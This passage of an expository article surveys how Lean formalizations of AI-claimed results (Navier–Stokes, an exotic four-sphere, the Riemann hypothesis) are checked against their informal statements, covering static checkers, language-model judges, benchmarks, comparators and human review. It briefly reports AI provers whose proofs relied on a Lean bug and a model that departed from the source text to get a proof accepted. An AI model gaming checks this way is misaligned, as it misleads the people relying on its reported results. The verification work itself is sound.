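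Σ |k|^(m + 1 − s).

The number of pairs k of size about r is proportional to r. With s = m + 4, the terms are 1/|k|³, so the sum behaves like Σ 1/r² and converges. With s = m + 3, it would behave like Σ 1/r and diverge, so the paper uses the fewest derivatives this method allows. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary and sums 1/|k|⁴.

The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than Lemma 8.6 and doesn't verify the lemma's bound. But the calculation above supports the paper's number, so the mismatch is no reason to suspect an error. It also doesn't affect the Lean proof at this point, because the theorem assumes that F has derivatives of every order.

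The second mismatch is in the uniqueness argument. Let w be the difference between the velocities of two solutions and π the difference between their pressures. The proof has to bound an integral of π and w near the edge of a large region of radius R. Write A for the size of the gradient of w in that region and B for a measure of the size of w itself. The paper's bound is

(C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)],

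and the Lean version is

C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)].

The last terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied in, but the first ones differ, and only the Lean bound involves A. Bastounis and colleagues attribute this difference to the methods of proof. Both proofs need to control an operator called the Riesz transform. The paper cites a published theorem about how this operator behaves on one class of functions. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about square-integrable functions, but it then needs a derivative of w, which introduces A into the bound. The Lean proof probably takes this route because it can't cite a book, so whoever writes it has an incentive to choose the method that leaves the least to prove from scratch.

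The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds only at almost every time. Neither bound follows directly from the other, but they seem about equally useful for the purpose. By a standard inequality, B is at most a constant times A + 1/R, so when A is large the first term of each bound grows no faster than A^(3/2)/R.

The lemma is meant to show that w = 0. If w = 0, the integral is 0 and both bounds are trivially true. But this doesn't justify the paper's derivation, which needs the bound to reach w = 0. As with the botched version of Euclid's proof, a true conclusion doesn't make the argument valid.

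Bastounis and colleagues state plainly that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. What they dispute is the inference from "Lean accepted the formalization" to "the paper's proof is right", and their two examples are enough to block it. (They also argue that no algorithm could guarantee faithful translation in general, which is a separate question.)

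It's less clear that OpenAI had promised anything more. The documentation offers formalizations of the "results presented in" the two papers. That description is accurate if "results" means only the main theorems, but not if it includes Lemma 8.6.

The critics made the comparison partly with an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. They told it that they were concerned about a particular lemma and asked it to point out discrepancies, which it did in about three minutes each time. Such a prompt encourages a model to find fault, but the critics then checked the Lean code themselves, and the passages they print show both differences. Their prediction that the Euler proof very probably contains substantial mistranslations too has weaker support, because they had made only preliminary checks.

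Comparing the paper with the code also requires finding the right passage. A separate file contains another pressure estimate, which the final theorem apparently never uses. That estimate doesn't match the paper, but the mismatch doesn't affect the result.

### One exotic sphere and six papers

In December OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerns two kinds of equivalence between spaces. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between them whose inverse is also continuous. They are smoothly equivalent if some correspondence is smooth in both directions. The function x³ from the real line to itself is continuous in both directions but not smooth in both, because its inverse has no derivative at 0. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because the identity map is smooth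 in both directions. Proving that two spaces are not smoothly equivalent therefore requires ruling out every possible map.

Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional manifold with the same general shape as the four-dimensional sphere S⁴ is topologically equivalent to it. The smooth conjecture was that a smooth manifold of this kind is also smoothly equivalent to S⁴. A counterexample is called an exotic four-sphere.

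Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) reproduces the Lean definitions. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
def SmoothConjectureFor (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ M, HausdorffSmoothManifold n M →
    M ≃ₕ 𝕊ⁿ → Nonempty (M ≃ₘ 𝕊ⁿ)

theorem smooth_dimension_four_false :
  ¬ SmoothConjectureFor 4
```

The symbol ≃ₕ means homotopy equivalence (having the same general shape), ≃ₘ means smooth equivalence, and `Nonempty` means that at least one exists. The theorem is that the conjecture fails in dimension 4.

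A missing hypothesis is more dangerous in a refutation than in a proof, because it can allow a counterexample that the conjecture was never meant to cover. Textbooks state this conjecture for closed manifolds, meaning compact ones without boundary, but the Lean definition doesn't mention compactness. The omission is harmless here, because a non-compact four-dimensional manifold can't be homotopy equivalent to S⁴. The Lean proof also uses a space that is homeomorphic to S⁴ and therefore compact.

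Go Check Yourself scanned 1,931 Lean files with 327,902 lines and found no missing proofs or added axioms. At publication, it had not yet compiled the code or completed its review of every intermediate definition. However, the headline theorem's statement uses general notions such as "manifold" and "sphere", in a form adapted from Mathlib. The special definitions behind the construction appear only in the proof, so a badly chosen one couldn't change what the theorem means.

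The journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that OpenAI had not run Lean or a comparator when it added the files to its repository. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that a separate public build of the same version then succeeded, using only Lean's standard axioms.

Lean supports the claim that at least one exotic four-sphere exists, which is all that a disproof requires. OpenAI claims much more in the six papers, which total about 465 pages, and specialists had only begun to examine those claims in early December. In one paper, OpenAI claims that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres. In another, it claims an exact value for a geometric quantity, the Yamabe invariant, of one such sphere, and a third paper is about what happens when such spheres are joined together. In the lead paper, OpenAI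 also argues that cutting a ball out of certain exotic spheres leaves a piece that can't fit smoothly inside S⁴. OpenAI says in its release note that the formal theorem does not cover the infinite family, the Yamabe value or the other companion results.

The formal code also doesn't cover the lead paper's proof. That paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to distinguish its spheres from S⁴. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. The Lean proof and the paper differ more here than in the Navier–Stokes case, where the Lean code departs from the paper in particular estimates. A fatal mistake in the lead paper would not affect the Lean theorem.

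Kim Morrison, who with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined the "lasagna modules" on which the Khovanov proof relies, immediately pointed out this difference. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the monopole route had a Lean proof and joked that the lasagna route might be nonsense because it had none. Morrison has started a repository with a plan for formalizing the lasagna proof and invited people to have their AI systems work on it. The new code will have to define the lasagna modules correctly and use them to distinguish the spheres, and someone who knows the subject will have to confirm that it does. Another Lean proof that an exotic sphere exists would not be enough, since the monopole code already provides one.

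## Automatic checks on formal statements

Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh give three Lean translations of this theorem, all of which compile. In each, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is continuous on K.

| Version | Extra hypothesis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | K is nonempty | Some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K |
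| Without "nonempty" | None | The same |
| Swapped | K is nonempty | For every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) |

The version without "nonempty" is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. The swapped version is true but trivial, since one can always choose x = y. A prover would prove it at once, and the kernel would accept the proof. Several kinds of software check for such errors before anyone relies on the statement.

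### Static checkers

A static checker needs no proof of the statement it inspects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote one that finds each subtraction a − b of natural numbers, constructs the guard b ≤ a, and tries to prove it from the statement's hypotheses. It uses three Lean tactics, which look for the guard among the hypotheses, simplify it, or solve it as linear arithmetic. If all three fail, the checker issues a warning. For example, n − 2 passes if the statement assumes n > 4, because that implies 2 ≤ n, but triggers a warning if the statement has no hypothesis about n. The checker handles division, square roots and logarithms in the same way, each with its own guard.

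The tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that hold, so false alarms are common. The checker may miss a guard that comes from a variable's type, such as when x belongs to a type of positive real numbers.

To reduce false alarms, a language model reads the code around each warning and checks for a guard. The auditors tested several models on 55 warnings they had labelled by hand, 42 of them real. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right 83.3% of the time, a modest gain over the 76% that a filter would have scored by keeping every warning. On all of ProverBench, GPT-5.2 cut 427 warnings to 277. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the model kept every known real problem, but it had discarded seven real problems in the labelled test, which also came from ProverBench.

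A simpler static check flags variables that a theorem introduces but never uses, such as a stray `n` in the Lean version of a 2024 American competition problem. A Lean setting can also turn undeclared variables into errors, which would have rejected the earlier theorem about primes that had a `q` in place of a `p`. But neither faulty version of the maximum theorem has an unused or undeclared variable, so these checks would miss both.

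### Counterexamples and contradictions

Most theorems have the form "for every x, if H(x), then C(x)". Such a statement is false if some x satisfies H but not C. The audit's checker looks for a counterexample among the integers from −10 to 10 and other small cases, and Lean confirms anything it finds. A more powerful test gives an AI prover the negation of the statement and lets it choose the counterexample. For the version without "nonempty", the prover only has to choose the empty set.

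A vacuous statement has no counterexample, because no x satisfies H, so the software instead tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Simple tactics are enough if the hypotheses include both x < 0 and x > 0. The olympiad problem about periodic words is harder, because the search has to try a period of 0 to find the contradiction.

When one of these tests succeeds, Lean has checked the result, so the formal statement is certainly false or vacuous, though it may still be a faithful translation of a source that was wrong. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the search may have been too short or too simple, as the audit's evidently was for most of ProofNet's false statements. Even a perfect search would not flag the swapped version of the maximum theorem, because it is true and its hypotheses can all hold.

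### Equivalence to a reference statement

If a theorem already has a trusted Lean version, software can try to prove that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2024) describes BEq+, the older equivalence checker mentioned in the section on audits. In each direction, BEq+ tries to prove one statement using the other as a lemma. It first tries to apply the lemma directly. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the lemma's hypotheses from those of the statement it is proving. If that fails too, it tries to establish the lemma's conclusion as an intermediate step and continue from there.

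The search must not have free use of Mathlib, which already contains the maximum theorem. An unrestricted search could prove the faithful version without using the swapped one. Poiroux and colleagues therefore allow Lean's search tactic to use only the candidate statement. This restriction makes the test miss many equivalences. On ProofNetVerif, BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the correct translations, up from 30.9% for a simpler version. A pass is good evidence of equivalence, but a failure is weak evidence against it, so the test is more useful for comparing translators over a whole benchmark than for judging single statements.

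A faulty reference can also make such a test reject a correct translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Axler's linear algebra textbook, where the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's reference for one exercise covers only complex vector spaces. A correct translation covers both cases, so it implies the reference but isn't implied by it. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 references and released corrected versions.

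### Translation back into English

Where no reference exists, a language model can describe the formal statement in English, and a person or another model can compare the description with the source. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use this method for claims about what Java code does. Their tool, Monty, uses a model to check whether each clause of the original has a match in the description, and vice versa. It repeats the comparison several times and discards candidates with an average score below 0.6.

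One of their examples is the claim that, after an insertion at a valid index, the element at that index is the inserted one. In a list of n elements, the valid indices for insertion run from 0 to n, because an element can also go at the end. A candidate that required the index to be less than n scored 0.525, since its English description revealed the missing case. Another candidate got a perfect score although it fails when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. Its description stated that the element at the index "equals" the inserted element, which does not reveal the failure.

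Mathematical notation can hide errors in the same way. A model would probably describe a − b over the natural numbers as "a minus b", which matches the source exactly but hides that 3 − 5 is 0. A description of the swapped version of the maximum theorem should reveal the mistake if the model translates the quantifiers literally. But if the model recognizes the hypotheses and writes "f attains its maximum on K", the comparison will miss the mistake.

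### Language-model judges

The most direct method is to show a model the source and the formal statement and ask whether they mean the same thing. Such a judge can in principle notice any type of error, but its accuracy varies greatly with the material. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compared a GPT-5.4-mini judge with human annotators. The judge wrongly accepted 9.8% of the unfaithful statements for miniF2F's competition problems and 73.3% for ProofNet's undergraduate exercises.

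The ProofNet result is easy to miss, because the judge agreed with the annotators 90.5% of the time. It wrongly rejected only 0.6% of the faithful statements. If a share e of the statements was unfaithful, the disagreements satisfy

0.733e + 0.006(1 − e) = 0.095,

so e is about 12%. A judge that approved everything would therefore have agreed with the annotators about 88% of the time. For a judge, the share of unfaithful statements that it catches is more informative than its overall accuracy.

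Adding another judge may not help much. Xu and colleagues also used a second judge that checks whether every claim in the source appears in the formalization, and it missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the first judge had missed.

False alarms can also do harm when a system revises whatever its judges reject. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a loop that stops once every check passes, a correct first draft can end up wrong only if some check rejects it. On ProofNet, 16% of the human-annotated problems began with a correct draft that some check rejected. Revision made none of these drafts incorrect, but on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences that the system translated into Isabelle, it turned correct drafts into incorrect ones in 8% of the annotated problems. The loop also prioritized the proof assistant over the judges. In two of the five cases on the Lean datasets where a revision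 damaged the meaning, a judge had flagged the change, but the loop kept it because it reduced the errors Lean reported.

Judges can also report errors that don't exist. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models about six types of error in 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its reports were correct. Both were much better at detecting missing content than wrong encodings. Such models can reduce how much people need to read, but people still have to dismiss about three false reports for every real error.

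Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a judge's score to decide whether a Lean proof counts as evidence for a step in an informal proof. The score is

√(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning,

with each part between 0 and 1. Because the parts are multiplied, perfect premises cannot compensate for a conclusion that scores 0. The full system located the first error, or confirmed that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% for a model judging the proofs directly. But the system also splits proofs into smaller steps, so the gain isn't a measure of how well the score detects unfaithful statements.

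### FaithAlign

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the judge noticed the right mistake, or all of them. FaithAlign, a benchmark Feng and colleagues released in October 2026, tests for this. It contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, along with the definitions and conventions needed to interpret them. Four experts in Lean and mathematics linked phrases in the text to the corresponding parts of the Lean code, and labelled each of the 4,982 links faithful or unfaithful. One end of a link can be empty, for instance when the code omits a condition. In the Axler example, the phrase that defines F is linked to the part of the Lean code that fixes the complex numbers, and only that link is labelled unfaithful.

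Eight models had to produce such links themselves. The best, GPT-6 Astra, reached 93.1% accuracy on whole statements (averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones), but found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements. It found all the defects in 4.5% of the statements with two or more. These figures imply that it found the defect in about 71% of the statements with just one. A statement may therefore still be wrong after someone corrects the errors in Astra's first report, so it is worth running the check again.

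Astra scored 47.8% on a measure that penalizes missed defects, false reports and imprecise marking of the text. Part of the shortfall arose because models often used a single link to cover several of the experts' links. But the models mainly failed to locate the relevant passages, since most of the defects they missed were in passages they had never linked.

A smaller set of 146 pairs omits the surrounding text. In 85 of them, the translation is faithful under one possible reading of the remaining material and unfaithful under another, so the correct answer is that its faithfulness can't be determined. Astra gave that answer for only 28.2% of these 85. When given text that settled the reading, it classified 96.9% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful versions correctly. It evidently could apply either reading, but usually adopted one without noting the choice.

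### Testing what a statement implies

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, June 2026) starts from a pilot study in which 19% of an AI translator's statements in graduate-level analysis were unfaithful. It proposes testing a statement's consequences. A language model reads the informal theorem and proposes "probes", some that should follow from it and some that should not. Software translates the probes into Lean and tries for up to 30 seconds to prove each one from the candidate statement. A score measures how well the results match the predictions. Candidates scoring 0.93 or more pass, those below 0.78 fail, and a person reviews the rest.

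To test the method, Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, a collection of 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements. (Their breakdown by subject and error type adds up to 2,132.) They made the unfaithful statements by applying fixed rules, such as dropping a hypothesis or reversing two quantifiers. The table shows the share of errors each method caught while wrongly rejecting about 3% of the faithful statements (2% in the first row).

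| Check | All errors caught | Type errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4% | 31% |
| Can a short search prove it? | 41.2% | 18% |
| Translation back into English | 58.9% | 40% |
| Language-model judge | 63.3% | 42% |
| Probes | 89.6% | 66% |

The paper's abstract gives the 41.2% as the result for compilation. The comparison probably overstates how well the probes work, because the model designs them to expose the same kinds of error that the rules introduce. A second test used 384 statements written by an AI translator. The probes' verdicts agreed with those of experts at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.58 for the judge and 0.81 between two experts. Using the score to choose among four drafts and to request repairs reduced the share of the translator's statements that were unfaithful from 19.4% to 10.3%.

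The method's logic is sound when the candidate is false. Suppose a translation of "a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there" omits "closed". The faulty version implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the open interval (0, 1), which is false, so proving that implication exposes the error.

True candidates are more of a problem because any two proved statements are provably equivalent. With unlimited proof search, no probe could separate the swapped version of the maximum theorem from the faithful one. The method relies on its searches being too short to prove the theorem from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that enough probes will detect an error, but their proof assumes that every probe has some chance of exposing it and that the search always succeeds when a proof exists. These assumptions cannot both hold when both statements are true theorems. Short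 searches also cause mistakes. In the test on the translator's output, 63% of the false alarms came from searches that failed to settle an implication.

### Tests on concrete cases

A simpler way to catch the swapped version is to test its conclusion on a case with a known answer. Let K be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x. This function has no maximum on K, so the conclusion should be false, but the swapped conclusion is true because we can choose x = y for each y. Somebody has to choose the case and know the right answer, and a statement that passes the test may still be wrong in other cases.

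Programs are easier to test this way because running them supplies test cases. One task in the HumanEval collection asks for the largest position at which a list's entry is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 30 formal specifications of this task. Eight shared a mistake that allows the answer −1 for every list, and only five were correct. Choosing the most common specification would therefore select a wrong one. The faulty specification also accepts every right answer, so revealing the mistake requires testing a wrong answer, such as −1 for the list above.

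Their method tries to avoid shared mistakes by having the model formalize each task in two different languages. Software builds both languages from fragments of ten draft specifications, so that no draft has the same structure in both. The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the software accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

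Dai and colleagues tested whether the accepted specifications allowed the outputs of correct programs and ruled out those of buggy ones. With GPT-5.4 mini on the harder of two benchmarks, 50.4% of the accepted specifications passed every test, compared with 26.4% for majority voting. But with Qwen3.6-Flash in reasoning mode on the easier benchmark, the figure was 68.8%, slightly below the 70.6% for translating each specification into English and back. The method also accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the tasks on the easier benchmark and 8.8% on the harder one. Across all models and tasks, between 31% and 56% of the specifications it accepted still failed a test or left the solver without an answer. Agreement between two translations is useful evidence, but these results don't justify trusting it alone.

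Monty uses concrete cases to find out what the programmer meant. It runs the Java code on many generated inputs and keeps two candidate statements: the best-scoring one that holds on all of them and the best-scoring one that doesn't. Then it shows the programmer a case in which the two differ, such as inserting `null` into a list. With a small model, Liu and colleagues found that 91.6% of Monty's answers were right on one dataset, compared with 75% for the model alone. On a second dataset, 85% were right, compared with 64%. In these experiments, a program that knew the right answers stood in for the programmer, and real users may be less reliable.

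### Comparator and axiom listings

A comparator, like the one Anthropic ran on its Fermat proof, checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. Past problems with AI provers are a good reason to run such checks. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?` could make Lean report success even though the theorem had never reached the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its prover relied on this bug.

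Another hazard is `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a claim by running compiled code. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed people to prove `False`, from which anything follows. Lean records this dependence as an extra axiom, so listing the proof's axioms reveals it. Lean's official Comparator doesn't permit the tactic.

Neither tool checks whether the trusted statement is the right one. If the trusted file contains the swapped version of the maximum theorem, a comparator will accept the trivial proof, and the listing will show nothing unusual. The comparator will reject the same submission if the file contains the faithful version, so it protects against substitution only when someone has supplied a faithful statement.

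### Is faithful translation uncomputable?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could do this job for every text. A faithful translator has to resolve the ambiguities in its source, and they rank this task as harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, but one can approach the answer as a limit by running the given program for longer and longer, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" from then on. The answers eventually become correct and stay correct, although one can't always tell when. Harder problems require several such limits, one inside another. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no finite number of limits is enough to resolve ambiguity in mathematical text.

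An invented example shows how choosing between two readings can become so hard. Suppose a text makes a claim about "every natural number n" without specifying whether 0 counts. A charitable translator might include 0 unless that would make the claim false. Suppose also that the claim for n = 0 is that a certain program never stops, and that the claim is obviously true for every other n. To choose a reading, the translator has to find out whether the program stops. Replacing the claim about the program with harder claims about whole numbers makes the choice harder still, without limit.

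This worst-case result rules out a program that resolves every possible text correctly, but it has no bearing on how often a program fails on the texts that mathematicians write. Similarly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary Lean statement has a proof, yet AI systems have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The reading of the invented example depends on the answer to a hard problem, whereas the open questions in an ordinary theorem are more like whether 0 is a natural number or whether a ring must have an identity. The textbook's conventions usually settle these questions, and if they don't, the translator can ask the author or report that the text is ambiguous. Astra's 28.2% on FaithAlign's ambiguous pairs shows that current models do this too rarely, but the worst-case result doesn't prevent them from improving.

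The mistranslations that Bastounis and colleagues found don't depend on uncomputability either. A wrong factorization of a cubic polynomial is unambiguous, as is whether a bound in the Navier–Stokes paper uses four or five extra derivatives. In the polynomial example, the model had to return a proof that Lean would accept and could do so only by departing from the text. GPT-6 Astra itself found the extra derivative once the critics asked it to look for discrepancies.

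## Human review of statements, with the Riemann hypothesis as a worked case

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper to accompany it. Alpöge's explanation, reported in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), is that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after publication, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

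Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the statement takes about two lines, and people had reviewed it long before Alpöge proved it.

### How reviewers test a definition

Anyone can propose a change to Mathlib, but other contributors review it in public, and a maintainer has to approve it. Reviewers usually want a new definition to come with basic lemmas. Later users need those lemmas, and they are hard to prove if the definition is wrong.

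Such lemmas help most when a definition looks nothing like the textbook's. Mathlib's zeta function starts from an integral rather than the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, but as Loeffler and Stoll recall, two properties determine ζ away from 1. It equals that sum when the real part of s is above 1, and it is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Mathlib has a theorem for each property, so a reader who understands those two theorems doesn't need to study the integral.

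These theorems also rule out a mistake at s = 0. The formula given earlier is ζ(s) = Λ(s) · π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2). Ordinary mathematics leaves Γ undefined at 0, −1, −2 and so on, and Mathlib sets it to 0 there. At s = 0 the formula therefore divides by zero, which Lean evaluates to 0, giving ζ(0) = 0. The true value is −1/2, so Mathlib's definition sets ζ(0) to −1/2 separately. Otherwise ζ would jump at 0 and nobody could prove it differentiable there. The formal Riemann hypothesis would also be false, because 0 would be a zero with real part 0. At −2, −4 and so on, the same division by zero gives the right value, since ζ is 0 at those points.

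The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that verified a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in 2022, used tests of this kind to help outsiders review the statement of its main theorem. That statement relies on many definitions that Mathlib lacked at the time. Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and their colleagues put it in a separate short file and added a folder of examples that prove familiar facts about the new definitions. A mathematician who knows the subject can read those facts without following the code behind them, but the examples cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

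Mark Adams, the developer of HOL Zero, has argued that a large formalization also needs an audit by people who did not write it. His main example was the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He proposed transferring the proof to a second, simpler system and reviewing the theorem, its definitions and its axioms there. This also protects the auditor from misleading display in the original system.

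Everyday use also tests definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formal artifact isn't worth much if nobody uses it. They describe how an AI company, Math Inc., formalized results on sphere packing that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than writing its own. The paper is mainly concerned with mathematical understanding, but the point also applies to faithfulness. A definition that hundreds of later theorems depend on has been tested many times, even if nobody set out to test it, while one that an AI system wrote for a single proof may have been tested only by that proof.

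### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard wrote on his blog Xena that people should ask four questions about Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. The communities answered all four for the Riemann proof in their certification.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
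| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Compiling the code can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because unknown code can in theory delete files. He soon ran out of memory, and told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

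Worries about bugs grew in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof, assuming ordinary set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Software can answer three of the four questions, but not whether the statement matches the claim. A small self-audit suggests that this is also where claims most often go wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied a similar list of questions to the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, though two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. But thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

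Avigad and colleagues made a similar complaint about OpenAI's October release. They found that many informal and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways", but gave no count.

### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition from Mathlib that Alpöge's main theorem uses. With arrows in place of some brackets, and with comments added, it is:

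```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- any zero of zeta
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →    -- except the trivial ones
    s ≠ 1 →                           -- and except the pole
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- lies on the critical line
```

Each arrow means "implies", so the three conditions followed by arrows are hypotheses. In words, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. One way to check such a statement is to remove each clause and see what goes wrong, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does with proofs in Lean.

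The clause `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of ζ. Without it, the statement would be that nearly every complex number has real part 1/2, and s = 2 would be a counterexample.

**The trivial zeros.** ζ is 0 at every negative even number, but the hypothesis excludes those points. The clause that excludes them writes them as −2(n + 1), which starts at −2 because n starts at 0. Without this clause, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2, not 1/2.

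Writing −2n instead of −2(n + 1) would be harmless. It would also exclude 0, but ζ(0) = −1/2, so 0 is not a zero anyway. Swapping "not" and "there is" would make the statement false again. The condition would become that some n satisfies s ≠ −2(n + 1), which is true of every s, including −2, where n = 1 works, so the clause would exclude nothing.

A clause that excluded too many points would be harder to notice, because the statement would stay true while covering fewer cases. Here a reader can list all the excluded points, which are the negative even numbers and 1. Any counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would have a real part strictly between 0 and 1, so the clause doesn't exclude any possible counterexamples.

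Ordinary mathematics leaves ζ(1) undefined, so the clause `s ≠ 1` excludes that point. The clause is redundant in current Mathlib, where ζ(1) has a junk value of about −0.98, so 1 is not a zero. Artificial Wasteland includes a Lean proof that the statements with and without the clause are equivalent.

In discussions on Twitter, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that Loeffler's first announced version lacked this clause. Nobody worked out the value until afterwards. Loeffler and Stoll took the episode as a warning that an AI system might settle a much easier statement through an uninteresting corner case while mathematicians believed it had settled the conjecture.

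The clause excluding s = 1 is redundant but worth keeping, because it makes the statement correct whatever the value of ζ(1). If someone redefined ζ so that ζ(1) = 0, a statement without the clause would become false, since 1 would be a zero with real part 1, not 1/2.

In `s.re = 1 / 2`, the left side is the real part of s, which is a real number, so Lean treats 1/2 as a real number too. If the division were between natural numbers, 1/2 would be 0, and the statement would put all the nontrivial zeros on the line Re(s) = 0. That would be false, since ζ has a zero near 1/2 + 14.13i.

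Textbooks often add that the nontrivial zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathlib's version omits the strip, which is redundant because the only zeros of ζ outside it are the trivial ones.

### Matching the statement to the proof

Someone who has read Mathlib's definition still has to know that the release proves that statement and not a different one with the same name. In principle, one of the 175,187 files in Alpöge's code could define a second `RiemannHypothesis` or change the meaning of a symbol, as in the earlier plus sign example.

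The community therefore wrote a short file that states the theorem without proving it and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in the release can affect what the file means. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche then confirmed that the theorem in the release is the one in the file. When Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, last updated his record on the evening of the release, con-leche's comparison had succeeded and Comparator was still running. The certification reports that both succeeded.

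According to Sutherland's log, this reduces the material from 1,468,418 declarations (Lean's term for individual definitions, theorems and the like) in the whole proof to 51,692 in the statements and everything they depend on. Most of the 51,692 are standard parts of Lean and Mathlib that thousands of other theorems use.

He also checked that the release used the official Mathlib by comparing 8,322 compiled files byte for byte. If somebody had altered the definition of ζ in a private copy of Mathlib, a statement file built on that copy would still have matched the proof, because comparing the two can't detect a change that affects both.

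Different versions of Mathlib raise a milder form of the same problem. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter rewriting of the proof, with about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. It uses the same file of statements, character for character, but builds on a newer Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions are the same in both versions but some lower ones differ, and he noted that nobody had formally checked whether the two are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled its 32 theorems about the statements against both versions, and all of them passed, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the meaning has not changed.

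### The release's own statements about L-functions

The release proves five theorems. One uses Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Another restates that definition in nearly the same words, and Lean accepts the two versions as equivalent by definition. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, and their statements come from the release itself. The communities' certification covers the Riemann hypothesis but not these three. Con-leche's comparison confirmed all five, but for these three it shows only that the code proves what the release's own file states.

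A Dirichlet character χ modulo N assigns a complex number χ(n) to each integer n. It repeats every N steps, respects multiplication, and is 0 when n shares a factor with N. Its L-function is

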